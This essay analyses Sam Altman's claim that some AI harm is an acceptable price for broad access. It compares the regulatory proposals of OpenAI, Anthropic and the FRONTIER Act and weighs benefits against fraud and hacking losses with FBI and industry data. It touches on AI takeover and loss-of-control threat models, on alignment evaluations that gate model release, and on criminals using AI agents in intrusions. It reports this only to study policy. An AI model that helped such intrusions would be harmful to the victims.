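Sora 2 is a fair test of the idea, and the results were mixed. Soon after its release, users posted fake videos that showed Martin Luther King Jr. and Altman committing crimes. OpenAI then stopped users from generating videos of King. The company had learned something, but only after the fakes had spread, and the block could not remove copies already in circulation. Other problems remained. The Global Coalition Against Hate and Extremism found that Holocaust-denial videos made with the app had collected hundreds of thousands of likes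 on Instagram within days, and it blamed the lack of a specific ban on hate speech in OpenAI's rules. People may have become more sceptical of video since those early days, but OpenAI's quick fix is not evidence of that.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give a fuller defence of resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to alter how they work. They would also put most defences against misuse outside the model. When someone asks a chatbot for a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether they want to sell shoes or steal passwords. Email providers and web browsers have a better chance of catching the theft, because they can check for a fake sender or a suspicious link.

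They can also point to software security. Attackers can use automated tools to find flaws, but developers can run the same tools first and fix the flaws before release. If AI makes flaws easier to find, it could therefore make software safer, which is a good reason not to assume that a more capable model always favours the attacker.

Altman can use only part of this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect resilience to appear by itself, and they ask governments to invest in it. Their point about slow organisations also applies to defenders. A criminal gang can switch to a new model in an afternoon because it has no procurement process, while a hospital may need years to replace an old records system.

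The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh doubts that small harms stay separate. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as an abrupt takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption reinforce one another and weaken institutions. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse.

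Individually tolerable harms can exceed what a society can absorb if they do damage faster than people repair it. Suppose a society can absorb 100 units of damage, each incident does 10, and people repair 8 before the next one. The society can absorb 2 fewer units after each round, so it begins the 46th able to absorb only 10, and an incident no larger than the first uses up the rest. If people repaired all 10 each time, the society could carry on indefinitely. The incidents are identical in both cases, so people would have to compare the rate of damage with the rate of repair, rather than examine a single incident, to tell whether the risk was bounded.

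Kasirzadeh's account is a hypothesis, and the invented figures leave out the fact that people usually repair damage faster as it gets worse. Banks that lose money to fraud spend more on stopping it. Her argument is more convincing where no particular person or company bears the loss, as when fake videos make people doubt genuine ones. That effect may be hard to see until a court case or an election depends on people believing a genuine video.

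Altman himself has questioned how fast society is learning. He gave *Vanity Fair* a long interview at about the time he spoke to Politico. According to *Altman深度访谈*, Zhao Ying's (2026) report on the interview for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, he said that policymakers had not yet grasped how steeply AI's abilities were rising, and he thought the next big problem would probably catch the world off guard.

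Altman also said that a year earlier, OpenAI could reasonably have released a slightly unsafe model, believing that nothing too bad would happen, but that this was no longer true. Gradual release depends on early mistakes doing little harm. If mistakes can now do serious harm, gradual release may not suit current models, even if it made sense for earlier ones. OpenAI has adjusted somewhat, since Altman told the magazine that it now tests models for safety during training as well as afterwards. Hospitals and local councils, however, have no comparable way to prepare for a model they have never seen.

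### Models behind the frontier

AI safety rules tend to focus on frontier models. Models one or two generations behind are a harder case for Altman's line, because far more people can obtain them and they remain just as capable after better models come out.

Many of them are open-weight models. The developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download the model, modify it and run it on their own computers. SiliconANGLE reports that nearly all major Chinese AI companies release their models this way. The best open-weight models are some months behind the most advanced models.

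Altman told *Vanity Fair* to expect "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from rival open-source models, Sunil reports. He nevertheless supports releasing such models. According to Zhao, he said that society would have to accept fairly serious cybersecurity incidents in exchange for the freedom the models bring. This is the same tradeoff he described to Politico, but with greater harm. Scams and hacks that come in such a wave are no longer the independent, familiar losses that an insurer could cover.

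OpenAI has a commercial interest in this warning because it competes with the developers of open models, and Altman suggested that OpenAI could help its customers defend themselves. But if he had wanted only to damage those rivals, he could have asked for restrictions on open models. He argued for tolerating the models instead. His warning also follows from how the models work, whatever his motives.

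An open model may have one of the four properties of a bounded risk: its probable uses are fairly easy to estimate, because researchers have had months to study frontier models with similar abilities. The other three properties are less likely to hold. The worst loss depends on what the model can do, regardless of how many better models exist. Incidents can share a cause, since thousands of attackers can download the same model and aim it at the same flaw. Victims may be able to restore their systems, but the developer cannot take back the model, so recovery is only partial. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block a dangerous user or withdraw the model, but once people have copied the weights, they can remove the safeguards and keep using it.

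Whether the risks stay bounded depends on how much of the danger from frontier models reaches open models, and when. In June, Amodei warned that Mythos, then Anthropic's new model, posed "very real risks" to cybersecurity and, in the wrong hands, could cause havoc in finance and critical infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic could control who used Mythos, but it would not be able to control who used an open model with the same abilities.

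A frontier company's safeguards therefore give defenders only limited time. Suppose an ability reaches open models nine months after it appears at the frontier, and hospitals need two years to replace the systems it threatens. If they start when the ability appears, they will be exposed for 15 months after it reaches open models. Access to the frontier model three months before its release would cut that to 12 months, if they had the staff to use it. For a flaw that software companies can repair in six months, the nine-month delay would be enough. Altman expects society to work out its resilience, and he may be right about up-to-date phones but wrong about old hospital networks.

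OpenAI's offer of help therefore covers only part of the problem. Customers who pay for its defences may be ready when the open models catch up, but a small hospital that cannot afford them will face the same attackers. Under HSE's approach, someone would have to ask what else could reasonably be done to reduce that risk. Possible measures include free early access for hospitals and public money to replace their old systems, neither of which would require a ban on open models.

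Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer measures like these to a ban. They argue that policies to stop powerful AI from spreading are fragile because they can fail as soon as one capable model gets out, leaving people who relied on them unprepared. That is a serious objection to restriction, but it does not make the remaining risk bounded. If no one can keep dangerous abilities out of open models, people have to finish preparing before those models arrive.

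Zhao reports that Altman compared the situation to aviation, where governments regulate aeroplanes extremely strictly and some still crash. Altman is right that strict regulation leaves some risk. But crashes are usually separate events, and investigators find out what went wrong. Regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type until the manufacturer has fixed the fault, but nobody can halt all use of an open model.

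## Broad access, and the trade Altman refused

To prevent every misuse of AI, a government would have to restrict control of the strongest models to a very small group. Altman rejected the extreme case, in which a single lab in San Francisco would control them.

Such a lab promises both safety and benefits, and people might live well under it. It could use its AI to cure diseases and give the medicines away. The public would mainly give up its say, because people could not choose what to use the AI for and would have no obvious way to replace those who chose for them.

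### How shutting people out could go wrong

Six weeks before the Politico interview, Altman explained to the podcaster David Senra how fear might produce a lab like this. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), he said many people are so nervous about AI escaping human control that they want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". They accept a guardian, which then becomes far more powerful than everyone else, and the public has no way left to correct it.

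Even an AI that obeys its owners perfectly could do harm, because the owners may be selfish or mistaken. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, published a condensed translation of the interview, in which Altman warns that overly strict rules could leave AI under the control of a few companies, a few oligarchs or one superpower.

His argument works best for abilities that do limited damage in the wrong hands, such as writing or ordinary programming. It weakens as the maximum harm a single user could cause increases. Suppose each person who holds a certain ability has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe with it, independently of the others. The yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is 1 per cent with one holder, nearly 10 per cent with ten, and 63 per cent with a hundred. Sharing the ability more widely makes each holder less dominant but makes a catastrophe more likely. Altman's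 refusal of catastrophic risk therefore commits him to restricting some abilities, but his case for access provides no way to identify them.

Public use also spreads power less than he implied, because subscriptions share the benefits of AI but leave most of the control with the owner. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, by Huxiu's count, but OpenAI runs the model and can change it, restrict it or cut a user off.

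Competition helps, because a customer OpenAI turns away can go to Anthropic or Google. Open-weight models help more, since users can keep a copy. OpenAI released two in 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and as of August Anthropic had released none. But SiliconANGLE notes that OpenAI's most powerful models remain closed. So the public already depends on a handful of labs, two of them in San Francisco, for the most advanced models.

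### Does anyone want a single lab?

Altman attributed the single-lab view to unnamed "people". Huxiu's summary of the interview attributes it to Anthropic, but in the translation below the summary, Altman mentions only a group in San Francisco. SiliconANGLE made a similar guess about his remarks to Senra, calling them "almost certainly" a veiled reference to Amodei.

Amodei's published views do not fit. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments, and asks for checks on both. He also suggests that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have AI at least as capable as the government's, which would be impossible if a lab kept its AI from the public.

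Writing an essay about sharing power requires little sacrifice, but Anthropic also sells Claude to the public, which a company trying to keep AI to itself would be unlikely to do.

Amodei comes closer to the rejected position in foreign policy. He wants democracies to share advanced chips with each other and deny them to their adversaries, partly because he fears that autocracies would use AI for permanent repression. His coalition would be far broader than a single lab and would admit new members that met its standards, but it would deliberately exclude whole countries. Altman, in Huxiu's translation, objects to chip controls meant to reserve the benefits for Americans and doubts that hardware controls can work for long, since a developer can train a model in one country and send the weights to another over a network.

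Altman also told Politico, according to Huxiu, that researchers at some labs had warned against public release because people could not be trusted with the models. He did not name them. But someone can want to withhold a particular model without wanting one company to own the technology permanently. Neither company has proposed such ownership, so Altman was most likely describing where he thinks excessive caution leads.

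### Regulatory capture

Strict rules could still concentrate AI if large companies shaped them to their own advantage, a problem known as *regulatory capture*. Suppose the law required a safety evaluation that cost $20 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 per cent of it on the evaluation, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40 per cent. The large company could support the law out of concern for safety and still gain from it.

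Technology advisers close to Trump have made this charge against Anthropic. The argument had intensified in August, when the investor David Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences (Fortune, 2026). Amodei replied to another critical investor that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as slowing technology down and leading to regulatory capture.

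Slashdot's excerpt from Politico's report ties Altman's single-lab remark to this charge of capture, but his quoted words are milder. He describes people who sincerely fear AI, whereas the charge is that a company uses such fears to protect its business.

Anthropic told Politico that its proposed rules apply only to frontier models, which answers the charge better than it answers Altman's point about liberty. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would indeed cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. These terms favour small competitors, because the start-up with $50 million in revenue would normally have no obligations, while Anthropic would pay for its own tests.

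Anthropic's thresholds do less to help a company that is about to become large, and such companies are the most likely to challenge the leaders. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, raises the same problem with OpenAI's proposals, comparing their audits and evaluations to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. How much this matters depends on the cost. A $20 million evaluation would add 2 per cent to the spending of a developer that already puts $1 billion a year into research, which is unlikely to keep it out.

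OpenAI faces the same suspicion. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argued that well-resourced labs already do everything on OpenAI's list, so a big company could easily meet the new legal minimum while a smaller one would have to build a department to comply. OpenAI's answer is nearly identical to Anthropic's. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants the requirements to apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and to spare start-ups and researchers far from the frontier. His essay appeared on 9 September, less than a month before Altman spoke of the "daylight" between the companies.

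### What the two companies support

Altman once asked for more regulation than OpenAI does now. According to Huxiu, he suggested to Congress in May 2023 that a new agency license the most powerful models and revoke licenses when necessary.

OpenAI has since increased its support for state regulation. It backs California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, three laws on the safety of frontier models. The last of these adds mandatory outside audits to the transparency and reporting duties in the other two. Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate who often criticizes the industry's lobbying, told Politico for *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois law had pleasantly surprised him. In September the company endorsed four more Californian bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots, and the screening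 of orders for synthetic genes. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and said the recent jump in AI's capabilities had led the company to reconsider.

OpenAI's lobbyists have endorsed a bipartisan House proposal to place outside evaluators inside the top companies. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July, fits that description (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that Lehane supported parts of the bill at a meeting with lawmakers in September. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment.

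Amodei goes further and proposes an aviation-style regulator. He compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if made carelessly. He wants qualified outsiders to test each model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only because of one of these dangers, and he asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

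The table compares OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, as Khan describes it, with Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act. The bill's details come from the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | The few at the frontier, with no numerical threshold | Those above 10²⁵ training calculations that also meet a revenue or spending test | Those above 10²⁶ calculations, with heavier duties for larger companies |
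| Outside checks | Yearly audit, plus a federal evaluation before release | Regular review by an independent evaluator, who publishes the findings | Yearly audit for large developers, plus a licensed verifier with continuing access for the very largest |
| Power to stop a model | The federal evaluator cannot block release | An agency or court could restrict unsafe models, with several possible designs | The commerce secretary can suspend a model if catastrophe is imminent |
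| State laws on frontier safety | Federal law replaces them | They stay unless federal law is at least as strict as Anthropic's strongest proposals | Federal law replaces them on transparency, audits and incident reports |

None of the three would do much about ordinary scams. Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint confines "safety" to extreme dangers and leaves out fraud, privacy, discrimination and lost jobs. Anthropic's four categories leave them out too. A criminal who used Claude to write scam emails to pensioners would break existing fraud laws, but the model's ability to write them would not block its release under Anthropic's framework. Altman presented his willingness to accept "some bad things" as a difference from stricter safety advocates, but Anthropic also accepts many of them in its proposals for frontier models.

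### Between one lab and everyone

In practice, developers have options between limiting a model to one lab and giving it to everyone. They can vary who gets the model, when, and which of its abilities those people can use.

In a *staged release*, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access as test results come in. OpenAI now does this inside the company. Its frontier model, Astra, had to pass a new alignment evaluation before more of OpenAI's staff could use it. In September, Altman halted the rollout of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short on an internal alignment evaluation. The halt delayed public access to that model by some weeks or months, while all the others remained available.

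Governments can test a model before the public gets access to it. Trump signed an order in June that asks leading developers to submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that federal agencies get up to 30 days with a model before its developer releases it to organisations outside government. The scheme is voluntary, and a month is a short time to find everything a new model can do, but the scheme delays access without denying it to anyone.

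Releasing a model in stages can also favour defenders. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, speaks of a "defenders window", the limited time people have to strengthen important systems with frontier AI before attackers have anything as good. Broad access on the first day would give attackers and defenders the model at the same time.

*Verified access* lets everyone use a model but limits its most dangerous abilities to people who show who they are and why they need them. Suppose 100,000 people ask for a model's strongest hacking tools, and 1,000 of them are criminals. An identity check that stops 90 per cent of the criminals and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the others would turn away 900 criminals and 4,950 honest users. The check is worth having if stopping a criminal prevents more than 5.5 times as much harm as refusing an honest user causes. That could easily be true for a tool that breaks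 into hospital networks and false for one that drafts emails. The check does less good once criminals can get the same ability from an open model.

Anthropic's framework allows arrangements of this kind. Anthropic expects that developers will give evaluators and other trusted parties early access to models, sometimes with the safeguards reduced or removed, and would require those parties to guard the models as closely as the danger warrants. Outside testers need versions with fewer safeguards because they can learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses every question about them.

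In biology, safeguards can also apply after someone has used a model. AB 1864, one of the California bills that OpenAI endorsed, would require companies that sell synthetic genes, or machines for making them, to follow federal screening standards. A student could still ask a chatbot how viruses work, but someone who wanted to build one would have to get an order past the supplier. The screening would apply whether an open or closed model had helped write the order.

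Altman's worry about guardians also applies to these schemes, on a smaller scale. If OpenAI or Anthropic decides which security firms get its best tools, it can favour its own customers, and a small charity or a foreign university may struggle to prove that it deserves access. Published criteria and a right of appeal to someone outside the company would help. Still, a company that has competitors and follows rules on access has much less power than a lab that controls everything.

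### How far apart the companies are

The widest gap is over who can stop a release. OpenAI's blueprint would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to evaluate frontier models before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and Khan notes that the developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. If the law gave CAISI 60 days for work that took 90, the developer could release the model 30 days before testing was finished. OpenAI would still face legal liability for severe harm, though the blueprint leaves the details to lawmakers.

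Even here, the gap depends on which version of Anthropic's plan Congress chose. The comparison with aviation suggests that a developer would need official approval before release, as a manufacturer does for a new type of airliner. Anthropic's framework also offers weaker options. In one, the agency could act only by taking the developer to court. In another, it could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk. The framework also says policymakers could begin with a lighter version and revisit it as models advance.

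The companies may also mean different things by "frontier". In Huxiu's translation, Altman opposes testing requirements and licences for models one or two generations behind the best, even if some harm results. His exemption moves as the best models improve, while Anthropic's computing threshold is fixed until someone changes it. Suppose the best models take 10²⁷ calculations to train, and a company that spends $2 billion a year on AI research releases one that took 5 × 10²⁵, a twentieth as many. Altman would presumably exempt it. Anthropic's framework would cover it, but the FRONTIER Act would not.

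Anthropic has the stronger argument here, because older models keep their dangerous abilities. But Altman has a practical point. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more developers, including some whose models pose little danger by the standards of the day. Anthropic partly concedes this by asking the agency to review its criteria every year, and both companies say rules should depend on what models can do. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would settle much of the dispute if evaluators could measure those abilities reliably.

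OpenAI and Anthropic disagree more clearly about open weights. OpenAI signed a letter supporting American open-weight models, and Lehane warned against using frontier safety rules to restrict them. Anthropic declined in July to endorse such models, SiliconANGLE reports. Of the companies' disagreements, this one best matches Altman's talk of liberty, because people who have a model's weights do not depend on a company's permission. The disagreement is less sharp than it could be, because OpenAI does not publish the weights of its best models.

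On most other points the companies had moved closer by October, largely because OpenAI had come to support rules that Anthropic already favoured. Altman's phrase "a lot of daylight" fairly describes their disagreement over whether the government should be able to block a model, but it exaggerates their disagreement over whether the public should have AI. The FRONTIER Act is a direct test of the remaining disagreement because its emergency power would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final one would last 90 unless renewed. Lehane endorsed the bill's outside assessments. If OpenAI also accepted the emergency power, it would have agreed that the government may sometimes overrule a developer, and its dispute with Anthropic would mostly be about how soon the government should do so and on what evidence.

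## The claim that good uses far outweigh bad ones

OpenAI and Anthropic would both release models that scammers can use. Altman's reason for tolerating that is that people will do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI. His argument runs:

1. People will do far more good than bad with AI.
2. A guarantee against the bad would cost much of the good.
3. So the guarantee is not worth having.

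The second premise is plausible because good and bad requests often look the same, as with Narayanan and Kapoor's persuasive email. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" that also includes translating texts, modifying code and building websites. To be sure of never helping a fraudster, a developer would have to refuse all such requests.

The conclusion follows if the guarantee would destroy more value than it saved. If AI's benefits are worth 100 times its harms, removing all the harm is not worth losing more than 1 per cent of the benefits. Restricting AI to a single lab would surely lose more than that.

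Altman didn't need such a large ratio of benefits to harms to reject the single lab. If the benefits were only twice the harms and the restriction destroyed 60 per cent of the benefits, society would lose 1.2 units of benefit to prevent 1 unit of harm. The size of the ratio matters much more for modest safeguards.

### Number and value

Altman spoke of people doing more "good stuff than bad stuff", which sounds like a count of actions. A count is not enough, because one bad use can do far more harm than one good use does good. The ratio that matters is

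(number of good uses × average benefit) ÷ (number of bad uses × average harm)

Suppose there are 1,000 good uses for every bad one. If the average bad use does 1,000 times as much harm as the average good use does good, the total harm equals the total good. For example, this would be true if the average good use saved someone ten minutes, worth $5, and the average bad use cost a victim $5,000.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to carry them out. That ratio is well short of orders of magnitude, but it doesn't test Altman's broader claim because most people use ChatGPT for things unrelated to scams.

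The estimate is also hard to convert into a comparison of benefit and harm. A scammer can send one well-written message to thousands of people, while someone who pastes in a suspicious text usually protects only themselves, and might not have paid anyway because they were already suspicious. But a single check could save a pensioner's life savings. "Up to" means that three is the top of the estimate, and the count may miss scammers whose requests looked innocent.

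### What each safeguard adds and removes

Even an accurate overall ratio would not show whether a particular safeguard was worthwhile. Take one that halves the harm and costs 1 per cent of the benefit, and set the total harm at 1 unit:

| Benefits to harms | Share of benefit lost | Benefit lost | Harm prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 to 1 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
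| 100 to 1 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.5 | +0.49 |

At a benefit-to-harm ratio of 100 to 1, the safeguard removes twice as much benefit as harm. At 10 to 1 it is clearly worth having, and if it removed only 0.1 per cent of the benefit, it would be worth having at both ratios. In general, a safeguard is worth having if the share of harm it prevents is larger than the ratio times the share of benefit it removes. Someone who agrees with Altman that the ratio is 100 to 1 should therefore still want a safeguard that halves the harm and removes less than 0.5 per cent of the benefit.

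By the same arithmetic, someone could support several safeguards and still reject a guarantee of zero harm. Suppose there are 10 units of benefit for every unit of harm, and each new safeguard halves the remaining harm but gives up 1 per cent of the remaining benefit. The first safeguard prevents 0.5 units of harm, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, and each gives up about 0.1 units of benefit. A fourth would prevent only about 0.06 units of harm while giving up nearly as much benefit as the others. The best policy would be to stop after three and accept the remaining eighth of the harm.

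An overall ratio also hides differences between uses. Suppose AI as a whole produces 100 units of benefit and 1 of harm, but its hacking abilities account for 2 units of the benefit and 0.6 of the harm. The ratio for hacking is then only about 3 to 1, compared with 245 to 1 for everything else. A check on users that removed a tenth of hacking's benefit and half its harm would lose 0.2 units of benefit but prevent 0.3 units of harm, so it would be worth having.

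Anthropic already has separate safeguards for hacking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models that block requests for prohibited work such as developing ransomware, which locks victims out of their files until they pay. Anthropic also has a verification programme that lets security professionals keep using the models for work that both attackers and defenders do. If the programme approves them quickly, the safeguards hinder honest users less and are easier to justify.

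A safeguard prevents less harm if the criminals it blocks switch to another model. OpenAI found that some of the groups it banned used several companies' models. The people behind one cluster of accounts used ChatGPT for phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or other private details) and also asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. If half the criminals a company blocks carry on with another model, the safeguard prevents only about half as much harm as the company would estimate from its records.

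Today's ratio of good to bad uses also depends partly on safeguards. OpenAI reported that its models consistently refused openly malicious requests. If refusals keep the harm low, it would be a mistake to cite the low harm as a reason to drop them. Judging a safeguard requires comparing current harm with the harm people would do without it.

All these calculations weigh a dollar of harm the same as a dollar of benefit, but HSE's test of gross disproportion gives harm more weight. With a factor of three, the test would require even the safeguard that gives up 1 unit of benefit to prevent 0.5 units of harm. The ratio of benefit to harm therefore does not determine the policy by itself.

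### What AI-enabled fraud costs

The best official figures on fraud come from the Internet Crime Complaint Center, the FBI's reporting service for online crime. It received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Of these, 22,364 referred to AI, with reported losses of $893 million. That is about 2 per cent of the complaints and 4 per cent of the losses.

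The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. At $5 for a typical good use, it would take 8,000 good uses to make up for one such loss. The difference in averages doesn't prove that AI makes scams more lucrative, because a few kinds of crime dominate the total:

| AI-related complaints, 2025 | Number | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
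| Business email compromise, such as a fake message from a chief executive asking for a payment | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million |
| Romance and other confidence scams | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | $1.4 million |
| Ransomware | 16 | $0 |

Investment scams made up 71 per cent of the AI-related losses. The FBI describes scammers who use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once, or to make videos in which a celebrity appears to recommend an investment. Voice cloning attracts a lot of attention, but victims reported losing just over $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which a caller may imitate the voice of a relative in trouble.

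The total could be too low. AARP (2026), the American organisation for older people, points out that victims often don't report fraud. Those who do may not know that a chatbot wrote the messages. The FBI thinks this is common, and cites the fact that victims linked AI to $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams. But that gap is weak evidence, since it would also exist if most investment scammers used no AI.

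Other problems push the figure up. A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions AI, so the total could include a fake trading scheme that only claimed to use AI. The total also includes the whole loss, even if the scammer would have succeeded without AI. Suppose a gang would have stolen $80 from a victim with its old scripts and steals $100 with a chatbot. AI added $20 to the loss, but the FBI would record $100.

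How much AI adds to a typical scam is uncertain. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and sound less like a non-native speaker's. Such messages could fool more people, but the scammers still needed fake websites, social media accounts and a way to collect the money.

The FBI did not track AI-related complaints in earlier years, so its figures don't yet show a trend. They also measure only financial losses. The 214 AI-related complaints about crimes against children recorded $9,866 in total losses, which reflects almost none of the harm to those children.

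### Hacking is harder to price

The FBI's figures are even less useful for measuring losses from hacking. Victims reported no losses in the 16 AI-related ransomware complaints, and only $32 million in all 3,611 ransomware complaints. The FBI normally leaves out lost business, staff time, damaged equipment and the cost of outside experts, and some victims report no amount. A ransomware attack could force a hospital to cancel a week of operations without adding anything to the total.

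AI companies have different evidence because they can examine what attackers ask their models to do. Guru, Moix and Klein, who work at Anthropic, studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much help the model could give, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from about 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second.

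That increase is worrying, but it doesn't show that damage grew by the same amount. Guru and colleagues selected accounts they had enough detail to analyse, so the 832 accounts are not a representative sample even of the users Anthropic banned. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. The score also counts potential harm, so an account could score highly without causing any loss.

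The findings on what attackers wanted are more informative. Sixty-seven per cent of the users sought help writing malware, while only 6.5 per cent used a model to move between computers inside a victim's network. This smaller group had some of the highest risk scores. Most attackers therefore used AI to prepare, and a small minority used it during the break-in itself.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows how much damage a few attackers can do. One group of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The group also collected sign-in tokens from the systems of more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Others in the network reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of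 passenger records.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such attacks are. A count of stolen records is also hard to convert into money. A passenger's loss may be only some worry and a new password if criminals never use the details, or thousands of dollars if they use them to open a bank account.

Unlike the FBI, Anthropic tries to work out how much more harm attackers caused with AI than they would have without it, looking at the speed, scale and depth of each operation. In October 2025, OpenAI had found no evidence that its models gave new offensive abilities to the hackers it banned. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing individuals who ran campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

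The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) introduced the hacking cases with the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Cheaper attacks can still do much more harm in total. If the cost of a break-in falls from $10,000 to $100, a gang can make money from small clinics and charities that previously weren't worth attacking.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, provides another kind of evidence by giving models hacking tasks in controlled environments. These tests can reveal a hacking ability before criminals make much use of it, but they don't measure the number of victims or the size of their losses.

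### What the benefits are worth

TechSpot doubts that the benefits are anywhere near as large as Altman believes, arguing that concrete benefits are hard to list, mostly limited to science, and often small or experimental. That is a fair challenge to promises of a cure for cancer, but most of the benefit could come from a very large number of small conveniences that news outlets would never report.

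The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to estimate the dollar value of those conveniences in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025. They asked American users how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, and the average was $98. Multiplied by 82 million regular users and 12 months, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024. Most users paid little or nothing, so nearly all of this value would be missing from company revenues.

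The method has an advantage over the FBI's, because people who name a price can consider what they would use instead. Someone happy to go back to a search engine should ask for very little. But people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when in fact they had taken 19 per cent longer. Models have improved greatly since then, but the trial is still a good reason to be cautious about self-reported benefits.

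The amount a user would want for giving up a chatbot also leaves out effects on everyone else. A student might want $200 to give up a chatbot that writes their essays, even if those essays make their classmates' honest grades worth less. A scammer would want compensation too, and the survey method would count that amount as a benefit.

Workplace studies can measure output directly. In *Generative AI at Work*, published in 2025, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support workers at a company that gave them an AI assistant at different times. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained the most. This is solid evidence of a benefit, but one company's support desk is a poor guide to the whole economy.

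Some of the strongest evidence that AI offers more than convenience comes from medicine. Robert Korom and colleagues tested an assistant built on an OpenAI model at 15 clinics in Nairobi in 2025, covering nearly 40,000 patient visits. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant. The study did not find a significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. OpenAI helped run the study, so an independent trial that measured patients' health would be more convincing.

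### Whether the figures support the ratio

Collis and Brynjolfsson's $97 billion is about 109 times the FBI's $893 million. On the face of it, Altman is right, and by two orders of magnitude. The match is partly luck, since the benefit figure is for 2024 and the losses are for 2025. The ratio also depends heavily on how much fraud AI is responsible for:

| Assumption about yearly US losses | Losses | Benefits to harms |
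|---|---|---|
| Only complaints that mention AI | $0.9 billion | 109 to 1 |
| Ten times that amount | $8.9 billion | 11 to 1 |
| All online fraud reported to the FBI | $17.7 billion | 5 to 1 |

The last row makes an extreme assumption about reported fraud, because criminals ran plenty of online scams without AI. Even so, the benefits are larger in every row. The figures support the claim that the good AI does outweighs the harm ordinary scammers do with it. They support "orders of magnitude" only if AI's share of fraud is small and unreported losses are not too large.

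In October 2026, hackers stole roughly $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by hijacking an AI tool. That was about seven times the FBI's AI-related total for 2025. Adding a loss of that size to the first row would cut the ratio from 109 to about 13 if all of it were attributed to AI. AI's share is probably much smaller, but the example shows that one year without such a large loss is a poor guide to the average.

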